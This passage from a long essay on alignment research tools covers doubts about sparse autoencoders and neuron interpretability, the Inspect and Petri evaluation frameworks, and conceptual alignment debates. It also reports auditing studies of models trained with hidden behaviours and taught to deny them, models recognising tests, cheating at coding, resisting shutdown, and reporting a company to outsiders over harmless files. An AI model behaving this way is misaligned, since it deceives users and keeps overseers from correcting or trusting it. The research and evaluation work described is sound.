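These scores are close, but the third version is less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical. Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept it was initially unrelated to. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, the study's main model, typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this version can learn a great deal. Fixing the directions completely is stricter, but Chanin's audit had already found that interpretability and probing scores hardly depend on the directions. The comparison is therefore stronger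 evidence against the metrics than against SAEs.

Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on artificial data gives more reason to worry about SAEs themselves. They packed 3,200 known features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. All four found mainly the most common ones. If SAEs for real models behave similarly, they may miss rare concepts, possibly including a model's plans to deceive its developers.

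TopK found 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so the task was possible. But real activations may have more structure than randomly chosen directions, which could make their features easier to find.

Korznikov and colleagues used open models, an open training library and tests from SAEBench. They could not use published SAEs, because each crippled version had to start from the same values and train on the same data as its ordinary counterpart. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. Three designs at five levels of sparsity, each in four versions, would come to 60 SAEs, or 720 GPU-hours for one layer. At $3 an hour that is about $2,200, so a small group could afford to challenge a method that large companies had promoted.

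### Why 138 studies disagree

Other researchers have reported that SAEs work well. In October 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* to find out why the conclusions differ. They separate four questions: whether an SAE recovers a known structure, whether a latent's description predicts when the latent is active, whether the model uses what the latent represents, and whether the SAE helps with a task. An SAE can succeed on one and fail on another. For instance, steering a model with a latent might work through a mechanism that the model never uses by itself.

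Studies that address the same question may also use different baselines. Some studies with positive results compare SAE classifiers with probes that use only the last token of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues let both methods combine information from every token, much of the apparent advantage of SAEs disappeared.

The rest of the experimental set-up can matter as much as the SAE. In one benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, a direct method scored 84.5 and an SAE method scored 42.3. But the direct method changed layer 20 and the SAE method changed layer 25, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. In another study, an intervention on sentiment classification gained 37 points with one prompt and three with another. Some methods also receive extra information. One repairs answers spoiled by a distracting document, but it is given the first token where the correct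 answer differs from the spoiled one, which a user would not have.

So we can't judge SAEs simply by counting the studies for and against them. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. To control a model's output, they recommend trying direct changes to activations before using an SAE. They think SAEs are more promising when a detailed, reusable vocabulary helps people discover things or compare many questions.

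### Lock-in

Shared tools can keep researchers using an inferior method even when everyone chooses sensibly. Suppose a group with good SAE tools completes six studies a year, each worth one unit. A new method would make each study worth 1.3 units, but without tools the group would complete only four, worth 5.2 in total, so it stays with SAEs. With equally good tools for the new method, it would produce 7.8. If each group waits for another to build those tools, they all keep using SAEs. This is the free-rider problem again, made worse because the SAE tools are free.

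Some of the evidence fits this account. When Kantamneni and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only two earlier negative results on practical tasks, although researchers had been improving SAEs for more than a year. Most of that work aimed to improve reconstruction and other indirect measures, which were easy to calculate and compare. After the negative results, Alibaba released SAE suites for its Qwen models, and Neuronpedia added SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues cites new SAE papers from as late as September 2026.

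Google DeepMind itself released Gemma Scope 2, a much larger suite than the first, about nine months after the negative results. A team can decide that inventing better SAEs is no longer its best use of time and still think that other people will benefit from existing designs. But the release made SAEs easier to use without doing the same for rival methods, so it probably drew some people towards a method that Google DeepMind had become less keen on.

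But continued use isn't always due to lock-in. Chanin, for example, trained several of the newer SAEs on Neuronpedia and wrote the audit of SAEBench, so he knew their weaknesses unusually well.

The case against lock-in is that people found the problems quickly and some changed course. Kantamneni and colleagues published in February 2025, seven months after Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope. Goodfire, which once built its main product on SAEs, has also broadened its work. Only one of the 18 items on its research page from January to mid-June 2026 has SAEs in its title, and that item is about whether they can capture the geometry inside a network. Titles don't always show a study's methods, but several name other approaches, such as studying a model's parameters directly. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicted in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers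 would need different tools for different parts of a model.

The free suites seem to have attracted people to SAEs before anyone had shown that the method was useful, and then made the method easy to test. Without Gemma Scope, fewer people would have spent time on SAEs, but doubts about their usefulness would probably have taken longer to establish.

Switching was also easy because the rival method, linear probes, needs no special infrastructure. Researchers could give up SAEs for classification with almost no extra work. A method that needed its own trained components, website and tutorials would be at a greater disadvantage, so lock-in is a bigger danger for the next ambitious method than it was for probes. The quick change of course in 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to how readily researchers would switch to such a method.

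Most of these tests also used the same few models. Kantamneni and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both got their main results from Gemma 2, for which good tools existed. Both studies also tested a Llama model, which helps rule out a problem peculiar to Gemma, but they provide little evidence about models released since.

### Simple methods first, and what is left for SAEs

In December 2025, Nanda's team argued more generally that researchers should start with the simplest method that might answer the question, and try something more complicated only if it fails. For example, when the team investigated a model that seemed to resist being shut down, they did not need an SAE to explain the behaviour.

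The rule reduces one kind of crowding because it discourages people from looking for problems to suit a fashionable tool. But how simple a method is depends partly on infrastructure. Training an SAE is a large project, while searching a finished one on Neuronpedia takes a few minutes. Someone following the rule would try an SAE much sooner on Gemma 3, which has a complete suite of them, than on a model that has none.

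*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the more demanding aim of understanding whole circuits instead of settling for whatever is useful now. It describes circuits that a person can often fully understand with a day's work, and expresses hope that better measures of interpretability could lead to a fully interpretable model of GPT-1's size. This research might have little practical use for some years, so judging it by whether it beats a probe today could end it too early.

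Defenders of SAEs mostly point to open-ended discovery, since an SAE might reveal a concept nobody thought to look for. In the exchange with Marks, a member of the Google DeepMind team compared SAEs to clustering methods, which suggest hypotheses that researchers then have to check by other means. The team member doubted that SAEs were better at this than simply questioning the model, which doesn't require a large upfront investment. However, researchers who use a published suite of SAEs don't have to make that investment themselves.

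Marks puts only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in such surprises. Marks thinks more of it lies in cases where nobody can collect data that separates a good process from a bad one. For example, a researcher with data on only male professors and female nurses can't retrain a biased classifier to ignore gender, but can read the labels on its latents and delete the latents about gender.

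Marks and others had shown that this works, but deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to do well too. Marks took this as a sign that the task was easier than it had seemed, which leaves the idea sound but less well tested. Another participant asked whether the problem would arise in practice, since someone willing to do a lot of interpretability work could usually collect data instead. It might arise if a model tells people what they want to hear, because examples that separate this from honesty are hard to collect when people don't know the right answer themselves.

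### Cammarata's claim about individual neurons

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged that premise in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons have one main job that a person can recognise.

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote treated it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron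 still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

Cammarata explains many other apparent mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects during training. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr".

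| Model | Cammarata's estimate |
|---|---|
| InceptionV1, last layer | Almost no neurons easily interpretable |
| The same model with later improvements in architecture, last layer | 99–100% easily interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning; in 2023 he could interpret 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | About 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

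A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can respond. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the two percentages describe different models. The fairer comparison is within GPT-2 XL, as reported by the Hindustan Times. With a random sample of 500, sampling error would move the 70% estimate by only about four points either way. But Cammarata used much better AI tools than in 2023, and his standard for what counts as an interpretation may also have changed.

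Nanda thinks that standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the work interesting but said that several of the examples still look like mixtures to him. The "iy" neuron's history makes "do it yourself" a natural extension, but somebody who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not predict it. If understanding a neuron means being able to say what will activate it, this one has at least two functions.

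That may also explain why other researchers start from the opposite premise. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, assume that neurons with several meanings are common and use a group of AI agents to separate those meanings. They and Cammarata might examine the same neuron, agree about every text that activates it and still disagree about how many concepts it represents. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also reports that randomly chosen neurons were generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits it describes.

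Even a clear label for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, could form part of a plan to take over the world. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two further objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because knowing what each neuron responds to is only a small part of explaining what the whole model does.

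Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen3-32B audit preliminary, and Goodfire has promised a technical paper. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support for working with neurons directly. The paper found that a model's MLP neurons represent its activity about as sparsely as SAEs do, and it introduced a method for tracing circuits through those neurons. That removes one reason for preferring SAEs, but a small set of active neurons could still be hard to interpret.

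### Which shared tools would keep their value

If Cammarata is right, the tools that would suffer most are those that translate neurons into something else.

| Shared tool | Its value if most neurons are readable |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens and NNsight | Unchanged, since both can already read and alter neurons |
| Open-weight models and NDIF | Higher, because larger models seem to have narrower, clearer neurons |
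| SAEs and transcoders for MLPs | Much lower |
| SAEs for the residual stream, the running total that passes between layers | Uncertain, because MLP neurons add to it but don't divide it into concepts |
| Labels for SAE latents | Falls with the SAEs they describe |
| Labels for neurons | Higher |
| SAEBench | Lower, since its main use is to compare SAEs |
| The 113 classification tasks | Unchanged, since they can test neurons too |

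Some of the neuron tools already exist. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, along with the model that wrote them. Neuronpedia began as a site for labelling neurons and could return to that without being rebuilt from scratch.

Neurons have a clear advantage as a basis for shared work because everyone who downloads Llama 3.1 8B gets the same neurons in the same places, so a correction to one label helps everyone. Two groups that train SAEs on the same model get different dictionaries, and labels for one don't apply to the other. Cammarata also argues that each explained neuron makes its neighbours easier to understand, by narrowing down what they could be doing. If so, output per person could rise as more people joined, provided they shared their results and the effect was strong enough to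 outweigh crowding. He has not measured this effect, and AI agents might do most of the labelling anyway.

Researchers can begin to test his claim with existing tools. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-32B* page hosts SAEs that Adam Karvonen released in May 2026 for the model that Cammarata audited. Someone could train probes on a few neurons, on a few SAE latents and on the raw activations, and compare them on the 113 tasks. If neurons did as well as SAE latents, researchers would have less reason to train another suite of SAEs for each new model. Neuron labels would also go out of date with each new model, but the neurons are already part of the model, so no one would have to train them separately.

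## Inspect, Petri and shared test models: tools for evaluating AI behaviour

Many alignment researchers study what models do without looking inside them. They might test whether a model lies to its users, helps someone plan a crime or can break into a computer. Their shared tools carry over between models more easily than SAEs do, because researchers can ask almost any model the same question. But unlike a software library, a published test can lose its value because models may learn about it.

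### How Inspect runs a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released a free framework called Inspect in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, a non-profit. AISI's documentation, *Inspect*, divides every test, or "task", into three parts.

In an example the UK AI Security Institute used in an earlier introduction, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for it.

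- The dataset contains many such questions and the expected answers, in this case "pantry".
- The solver is the procedure for getting an answer. It can ask the model once, tell it to reason step by step and check its work, or let it use tools for many turns on an isolated machine.
- The scorer decides whether the answer is right. It can search for the word "pantry", or ask another model whether a longer reply means the same thing.

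Researchers name the model in the command that starts an Inspect test, so they can switch models by changing a few words. Inspect can connect to more than 20 model providers. Like CircuitKIT's common format for circuits, Inspect lets each new test work with every supported model, and each new model work with every existing test.

Comparing models on the same test can still be unfair, since a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) explain in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that they don't tune prompts to each model. This keeps results consistent but, they acknowledge, may favour some models.

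### The public collection

Abbas, Waggoner and Olive were maintaining Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that run on Inspect. AISI founded it with Arcadia Impact in London and the Vector Institute in Canada. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had each been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, so work was duplicated and nobody reviewed the code.

When it launched in November 2024, the collection had dozens of tests from more than a dozen contributors. By then, more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect itself. The collection grew to over 70 tests by July 2025, over 90 by September and over 120 by May 2026. Its users include AISI, AISI's American counterpart CAISI, and the independent evaluator METR. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking ability, on the collection's.

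Many of the tests came from volunteers, whom Arcadia Impact organised into five-week groups of five to ten engineers with one manager. Each volunteer took a published test and rewrote it for Inspect, and a partner checked the result. They then ran a leading model on the new version to see whether its score came within 5% of the published one. Abbas and colleagues say that mismatches were fairly common, because papers often leave out settings that affect the score. To save money, volunteers often ran only 10–20% of the questions or stopped at $100.

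An AISI engineer quoted in a funding request by Arcadia Impact says that bug reports and feature requests from people using the collection have helped guide the development of Inspect. Inspect users who have never used the collection can therefore benefit from other people's use of it, which is the kind of feedback that increasing returns require.

### Why the collection stopped taking new tests

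Each contribution also makes work for the maintainers. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but got enough for only 1.2. Arcadia expected to have less than two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to respond promptly to most bug reports and proposed changes. It raised $50,000 from individual grantmakers on Manifund to cover the gap. Neel Nanda gave $20,000 of this but thought a larger funder should take over.

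Suppose maintainers have 2,000 hours a year, each new test takes 20 hours to review, and each existing test takes 10 hours a year to keep working. With 50 tests, they spend 500 hours on upkeep and have time to add 75 more. With 120 tests they can add 40, and with 200 they can't add any. A test might still be well worth adding at that point. If 20 groups would otherwise each spend 40 hours writing it, adding it would save those groups 800 hours and take the maintainers 30 in the first year, but the groups don't employ the maintainers.

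The maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests on 8 May 2026. *About the Register* explains that thorough checks on every submission had created too much friction, and that keeping so many tests compatible in one package was unsustainable. Authors now keep their tests in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists them in a register with a link to a fixed version of the code.

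The change moves upkeep from the maintainers to the authors, and it also means less checking. According to the Inspect Evals register guide, automated checks look at whether the code exists and isn't a duplicate, and then a Claude model checks that it looks runnable, safe and consistent with its description. Those checks can't establish that a test measures what its author says it does, so each user has to find out separately. Some users were already doing this before the change because they didn't trust all the tests in the collection.

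By November the maintainers had also restricted changes to existing tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) says the maintainers accept code only from contributors they have approved in advance. Everyone else can report a problem and upload records that demonstrate it. AI agents that write research code make it easier to propose changes, so reviewers' time is probably even scarcer.

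More contributors therefore produced more tests, but also more work for a few maintainers. In the earlier model, F rose along with the benefit. Each extra test also helps only people who want to measure the same thing. Someone studying deception gains little from another mathematics benchmark, so doubling the number of tests is unlikely to make everyone 19% more productive.

### Petri: one model tests another

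A test with fixed questions works well when the researcher knows what to ask. But to try out a new idea about how a model might misbehave, researchers used to have to build a realistic setting, run the model in it and read the transcripts. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool built on Inspect that uses other models to do most of this work.

1. The researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph that describes a situation. For example, a company has given an AI agent access to its files, and the files show that it is pouring clean water into the ocean and would rather keep this quiet.
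2. An auditor model fills in the details. It plays the user and simulates the agent's tools, so when the agent opens a folder of emails, the auditor makes up the emails.
3. The target, which is the model under study, responds. The auditor chooses its next message accordingly, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
4. A judge model quotes the important passages from the transcript and gives it a score from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.

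In this example, some models tried to report the company to outsiders, even though the water was harmless according to the files. Anthropic's researchers take this as a sign that models respond partly to the story's narrative pattern rather than to the harm involved.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports a first study of 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor, which gave 555 transcripts for each target. The same five models judged every transcript, which gave 2,775 sets of scores per target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best on most dimensions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users more often.

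Using several judges was sensible, because GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models, including itself, as better behaved than the other judges did. Averaging over five judges reduces this bias, but it can't correct for the choice of scenarios, which Anthropic wrote. One of Anthropic's own models scored near the top. Anthropic describes the study as a pilot, not a definitive benchmark, and says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

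Petri can save a lot of time. In an example from Anthropic, a test of whether models rely on their written reasoning took more than an afternoon to build from scratch and about 15 minutes to rebuild with Petri. However, the researchers had already worked out the design before the rebuild, so Petri would probably save a smaller share of the time on a new test. People also still have to think of good scenarios.

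### Who improves Petri

According to Anthropic, AISI used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its public release. AISI has since made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. In 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs with the release of its third version, partly so that people would see its results as neutral. AISI staff worked with Meridian Labs on Dish, an add-on that tests a model inside the software that companies use to run it.

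Some of these improvements help every user, whatever behaviour they study, but they have come mostly from a few organisations that already work closely together, as with the tools for SAEs. In January 2026, when there were 181 seed instructions, Anthropic invited the public to contribute more. Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, puts the number at more than 170. Some seeds may have replaced others, but the total has not grown much as the number of users has increased. Researchers may prefer to write seeds for their own projects and not share them, since sharing takes extra work and someone has to review the result.

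### Models with known hidden behaviours

When Petri finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be well behaved or Petri may have missed something. To tell the difference, researchers need models with known faults, much as Chanin needed artificial data with known features to test SAEBench.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B and each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters everybody, one quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

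The researchers taught each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers trained them further not to, using one of two methods. With four combinations for each behaviour, this produced 56 models. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on documents admitted the behaviour about 51% of the time before the further training and about 2% of the time after the more effective method.

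An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and offered up to ten guesses about what was wrong with it. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
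| Conversation and a change to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation and varied prompts from a second model (three versions) | 51.6–58.0% |

Tools that read or change activations did worse than the best tools that only used prompts. The investigator could also use the SAEs that Goodfire had published for Llama 3.3 70B, but these helped little overall. On one group of models that opposed AI regulation, they raised the investigator's successes from one to eight in 16 attempts, but three other tools raised them to 14 or 15.

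The investigator often failed to use good evidence. When it had summaries from Petri, it asked the model about a third as many questions of its own, and many of those followed up Petri's suggestions. Most scenarios in this first version of Petri concerned sabotage, which had little to do with the 14 behaviours, so the result reflects the poor match between tool and task more than Petri's general usefulness. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also fairly weak by now, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same tools.

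The variety of the models mattered. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest quarter of the models, which had learned from documents, but only 22.2% with the hardest, which had learned from conversations. On the hardest quarter, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A group that had trained only the easy kind would have been far too confident in its methods.

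These models may still be easier to investigate than one that picked up a fault by accident, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained a single narrow behaviour into each. But few groups could afford to make 56 models for one experiment, and anyone can now test a new method on these. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* already uses them to test two methods that compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Each study gives later ones another result to compare with, so the benchmark becomes more useful as more people use it, at least for a while.

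### How a public test loses value

Many researchers can use the same public test, but unlike software, it can become less useful as more people use it. Each time someone posts its questions or discusses the answers online, the next model is more likely to have been trained on them.

Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's questions unaided, but its training data included 20% of the answers. It will score about 68%, because it gets that 20% right, plus 60% of the rest. A better model that scored 65% without having seen any answers would look worse. A test also stops being informative when leading models get nearly everything right. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* therefore prioritises tests that leading models still find difficult.

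The main problem with testing behaviour is that a model may realise it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Petri's developers have documented this in detail. Its early scenarios contained obvious clues, such as messages dated 2024 in tests of models that had learned about later events. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a model that rejects unrealistic moves by the auditor, and its developers rewrote many of the scenarios. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. A drop of that size would take a model from saying so in 20% of transcripts to about 10.5%.

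That measure misses cases where a model recognises the test but doesn't mention it. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a stricter measure, in which a judge model sees a transcript from Petri and another from real use and has to pick which is real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick Petri's half the time. In tests of whether a model cheats at programming, the judge picked Petri's 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system instructions, tools and code. The three researchers, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, then added the method to Petri for everyone to use.

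It worked less well when the situation was suspicious. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the judge almost never chose Petri's transcript. Even with a rewrite and the same real materials, the judge chose it only 19.3% of the time. Kissane and colleagues also found that making the programming tests more realistic did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Recognisable tests can therefore still give accurate results, but researchers can't assume that they will.

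This problem gets worse mainly because models become better at detecting unrealistic scenarios. Sharing probably isn't the main cause, because an unrealistic scenario would look unrealistic even if its author had never published it. But the problem does mean that maintainers have to keep replacing tests as well as updating them. If each test in the earlier example stayed useful for two years, maintainers with 2,000 hours a year would have to replace half the collection annually, and could maintain only 100 tests instead of 200.

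### Private and renewed tests

One remedy is to keep the questions secret. Abbas and colleagues call for a single trusted procedure for storing private tests and giving researchers access to them, because test authors currently restrict access in different ways. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes, and Chanin could audit SAEBench only because its code was public.

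Another remedy is to keep writing new tests, and models can do much of the writing. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* presents a tool that takes a description of a behaviour, such as telling users what they want to hear, and generates new scenarios to test for it. Because the scenarios are new, developers can't already have trained a model on them. But they may be easier or harder than the old ones, so researchers also have to run older models on them to tell whether models have improved.

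The hidden behaviours in AuditBench will probably need renewing too. The full list is public, and every model's instructions give it the same made-up name, PRISM-4. A future AI investigator trained on the paper could recognise the name and guess the behaviour from the list. The researchers also published their method for making the models, so another group can train a new set and keep its behaviours secret.

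In all these cases, researchers can share the tools and keep their content private. A laboratory can run secret questions on Inspect, or write its own seeds for Petri, and still benefit from others' improvements to the code. But the more content researchers keep private, the less each newcomer adds to what others can use.

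## Conceptual alignment research, where there is little to share

Some alignment researchers seldom train or test models. They use argument and mathematics to work out what it would mean for a system far more capable than people to be aligned, and which methods might still work on such a system. A library for reading a model's activations does not help them much. Their field is a useful contrast with interpretability because it shows how researchers fare when they share few tools.

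### Soares on researchers who do not stack

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that worked on alignment theory for many years, argued in a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong that skilled alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he wrote, each newcomer with the vision to lead research pursues a new direction. In his view, Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Paul Christiano's programmes did not speed each other up, and John Wentworth's arrival did little to speed up either one. He said much the same of Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy.

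A leader sometimes finds one or two people who see the problem the same way. Soares thought that with their help and good operational support, the leader might go about twice as fast. He had also tried several ways to get people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction, and had failed.

Soares didn't think anyone was doing anything wrong. The space of possible approaches is very large, and most people can make progress only when an intuition guides them. Useful intuitions are rare, so two people who each have one will rarely have the same one. He thought that new fields often begin like this, but it worried him because time might be short. In what he called a crappy toy model, every leader's approach succeeds after 30 years of study, so adding a hundred more leaders saves no time, even though none of them duplicates anyone else's work.

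### What extra directions are worth

One commenter replied that the toy model was wrong in an important way, because some new directions might succeed much sooner than others. Suppose each direction takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. One direction takes 30 years on average, the quickest of four takes 18, and the quickest of nineteen takes 12. Trying more directions therefore shortens the expected wait, but never below 10 years, whereas four researchers whose work on one direction added up perfectly would need only 7.5 years on average.

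Another commenter looked at the value of the best result instead of the time it takes. They had once simulated attempts with heavy-tailed results, where a few are worth far more than the rest, and found that the expected value of the best result rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

For example, suppose that 90% of research directions are worth 1, 9% are worth 10 and 1% are worth 100. The table compares the best of several such directions with the highest of the same number of dice rolls, which are never far from average.

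| Attempts | Expected best direction | Expected highest die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| 16 | 21.7 | 5.9 |
| 64 | 52.7 | 6.0 |

Here the best direction improves by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 each time the number of attempts quadruples, which is a large gain but less than proportional. How close the gain comes to proportional depends on the tail of the distribution. In a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed one, the chance that a result exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^α. *Extreme bandits* (2026) shows that when α is above 1, the expected best of n attempts grows roughly as n^(1/α). Ten times as many attempts make the best result about 8.1 times as good if α is 1.1, 4.6 times if it is 1.5, and 2.2 times if it is 3. The commenter's result therefore requires α to be close to 1. Jones (2023) shows that with an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail,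 the best result grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

The exponent 1/α plays the same role here as λ, the crowding exponent in the earlier model. The best result per researcher falls as people join if α is above 1, but it would typically rise if α were below 1, giving the field increasing returns even without shared tools. *Economy of scales in R&D with block-busters* analyzes the case of α below 1 for a company's portfolio of new products. With α at two thirds, doubling the number of projects would typically multiply their total value by about 2.8. Nobody appears to have measured α for alignment ideas. The tail must also end somewhere, because no method can improve on one that fully solves the problem.

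The simulation also assumes that attempts are independent and that people can recognise the best one. Researchers who have read the same posts and attended the same training programmes probably make related mistakes, so 16 of them may do no better than a smaller number of independent researchers. The second assumption is the more serious difficulty. Anyone can see which die shows the highest number, but theorists who disagree about the problem may also disagree about who has made the most progress on it. As the commenter conceded, Soares's point still holds if every direction needs some minimum amount of time.

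Other replies questioned the standard Soares had set. One commenter noted that nobody expects a million people to build a nuclear power plant a thousand times faster than 1,000 people can. The commenter added that organising a team is a separate skill from research, so a good researcher should expect to fail at it repeatedly. Soares's failed attempts are therefore only weak evidence that stacking is impossible. Another reply pointed to academia, where norms force people to build on each other's work. Such norms probably help with stacking, but they may also keep people close to familiar ideas, as Chu and Evans suspected of large fields.

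### Disagreement about what counts as alignment

An argument from June 2026 shows how little agreement there is. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, wrote that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They listed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is pursuing an idea of Christiano's; parts of Google DeepMind; some scattered academics and independent researchers; and probably a new organisation called Sequent. They classed most other safety work, such as evaluations, policy and demonstrations of misbehaviour, as indirect. They did not call this a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. They later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and added that much of the other work also aims, less directly, at aligned superintelligence.

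A commenter replied with an estimate that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, which is "still far from 'almost nobody'". The commenter included research on supervising capable models, how training generalises, mechanistic interpretability and behavioural tests, and expected many of its lessons to remain important as systems become more powerful. The commenter also thought that ARC's work was among the most promising on the conceptual difficulties and that machine-learning researchers underrate such work, but that it would be "a huge mistake" to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help.

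Much of the dispute is about whether lessons from today's models will carry over to stronger ones. Someone setting out the case for the narrow list suggested that the methods that are easiest now often depend on the model being weak. Others argued about the history of science. One commenter said that nearly every science grew by trial and error guided by a narrow understanding, and another offered general relativity as a counterexample, since Einstein developed it largely from principles. A third agreed that untested theory has a poor record, but thought theory was still the better of two bad options because experimenting on a superintelligence could kill everyone.

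Some participants also meant different things by alignment. It could require methods that work at any level of capability, or only methods that work on the first superintelligent systems long enough for those systems to help align their successors. It could mean giving a system human values, or only making sure it follows its instructions. A system with terrible aims that never acted on them would count as aligned only under the instruction-following definition.

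A lack of shared tools may help explain why conceptual research is fragmented, but that lack is probably itself partly a result of disagreement about the problem. Disagreement alone does not prevent sharing. Marks and Nanda disagreed about what the failures of SAEs meant, but researchers on both sides could use the same models and argue about the same scores. TransformerLens doesn't require its users to believe anything in particular about neural networks. A definition of "agent" or "aligned" is harder to share, because accepting it often means accepting one side's view of the problem.

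Soares's exceptions fit this explanation. Leaders went faster when they found people who saw the problem as they did, apparently without any new software. ARC's staff can work together on one idea because they also see the problem the same way. These examples suggest that agreement matters more than tools for getting theorists to work together at all, but they are only a few small groups, so they don't show how large such a group could usefully become.

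### What theorists can share

Theory does have some shared materials. A textbook saves a newcomer months of reading scattered posts, and an agreed definition lets one person use another's theorem. A good problem list records which ideas have already failed. ARC's 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) does something like this. ELK is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when, for example, somebody has tampered with the sensors people use to check on it. The report goes through a series of proposals and explains how each could fail, so newcomers don't have to rediscover the same objections.

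Computer-checked proofs can also save work, because once a program has verified every step, other researchers can rely on the theorem without checking the proof themselves. But the check doesn't show whether the definitions describe the danger people care about. Suppose researchers prove that a certain kind of agent never resists being switched off, but their definition of resistance leaves out persuading the operator not to press the button. The proof could be correct and the agent still unsafe. As proofs become easier to write and check, choosing the right definitions will be a larger share of the work.

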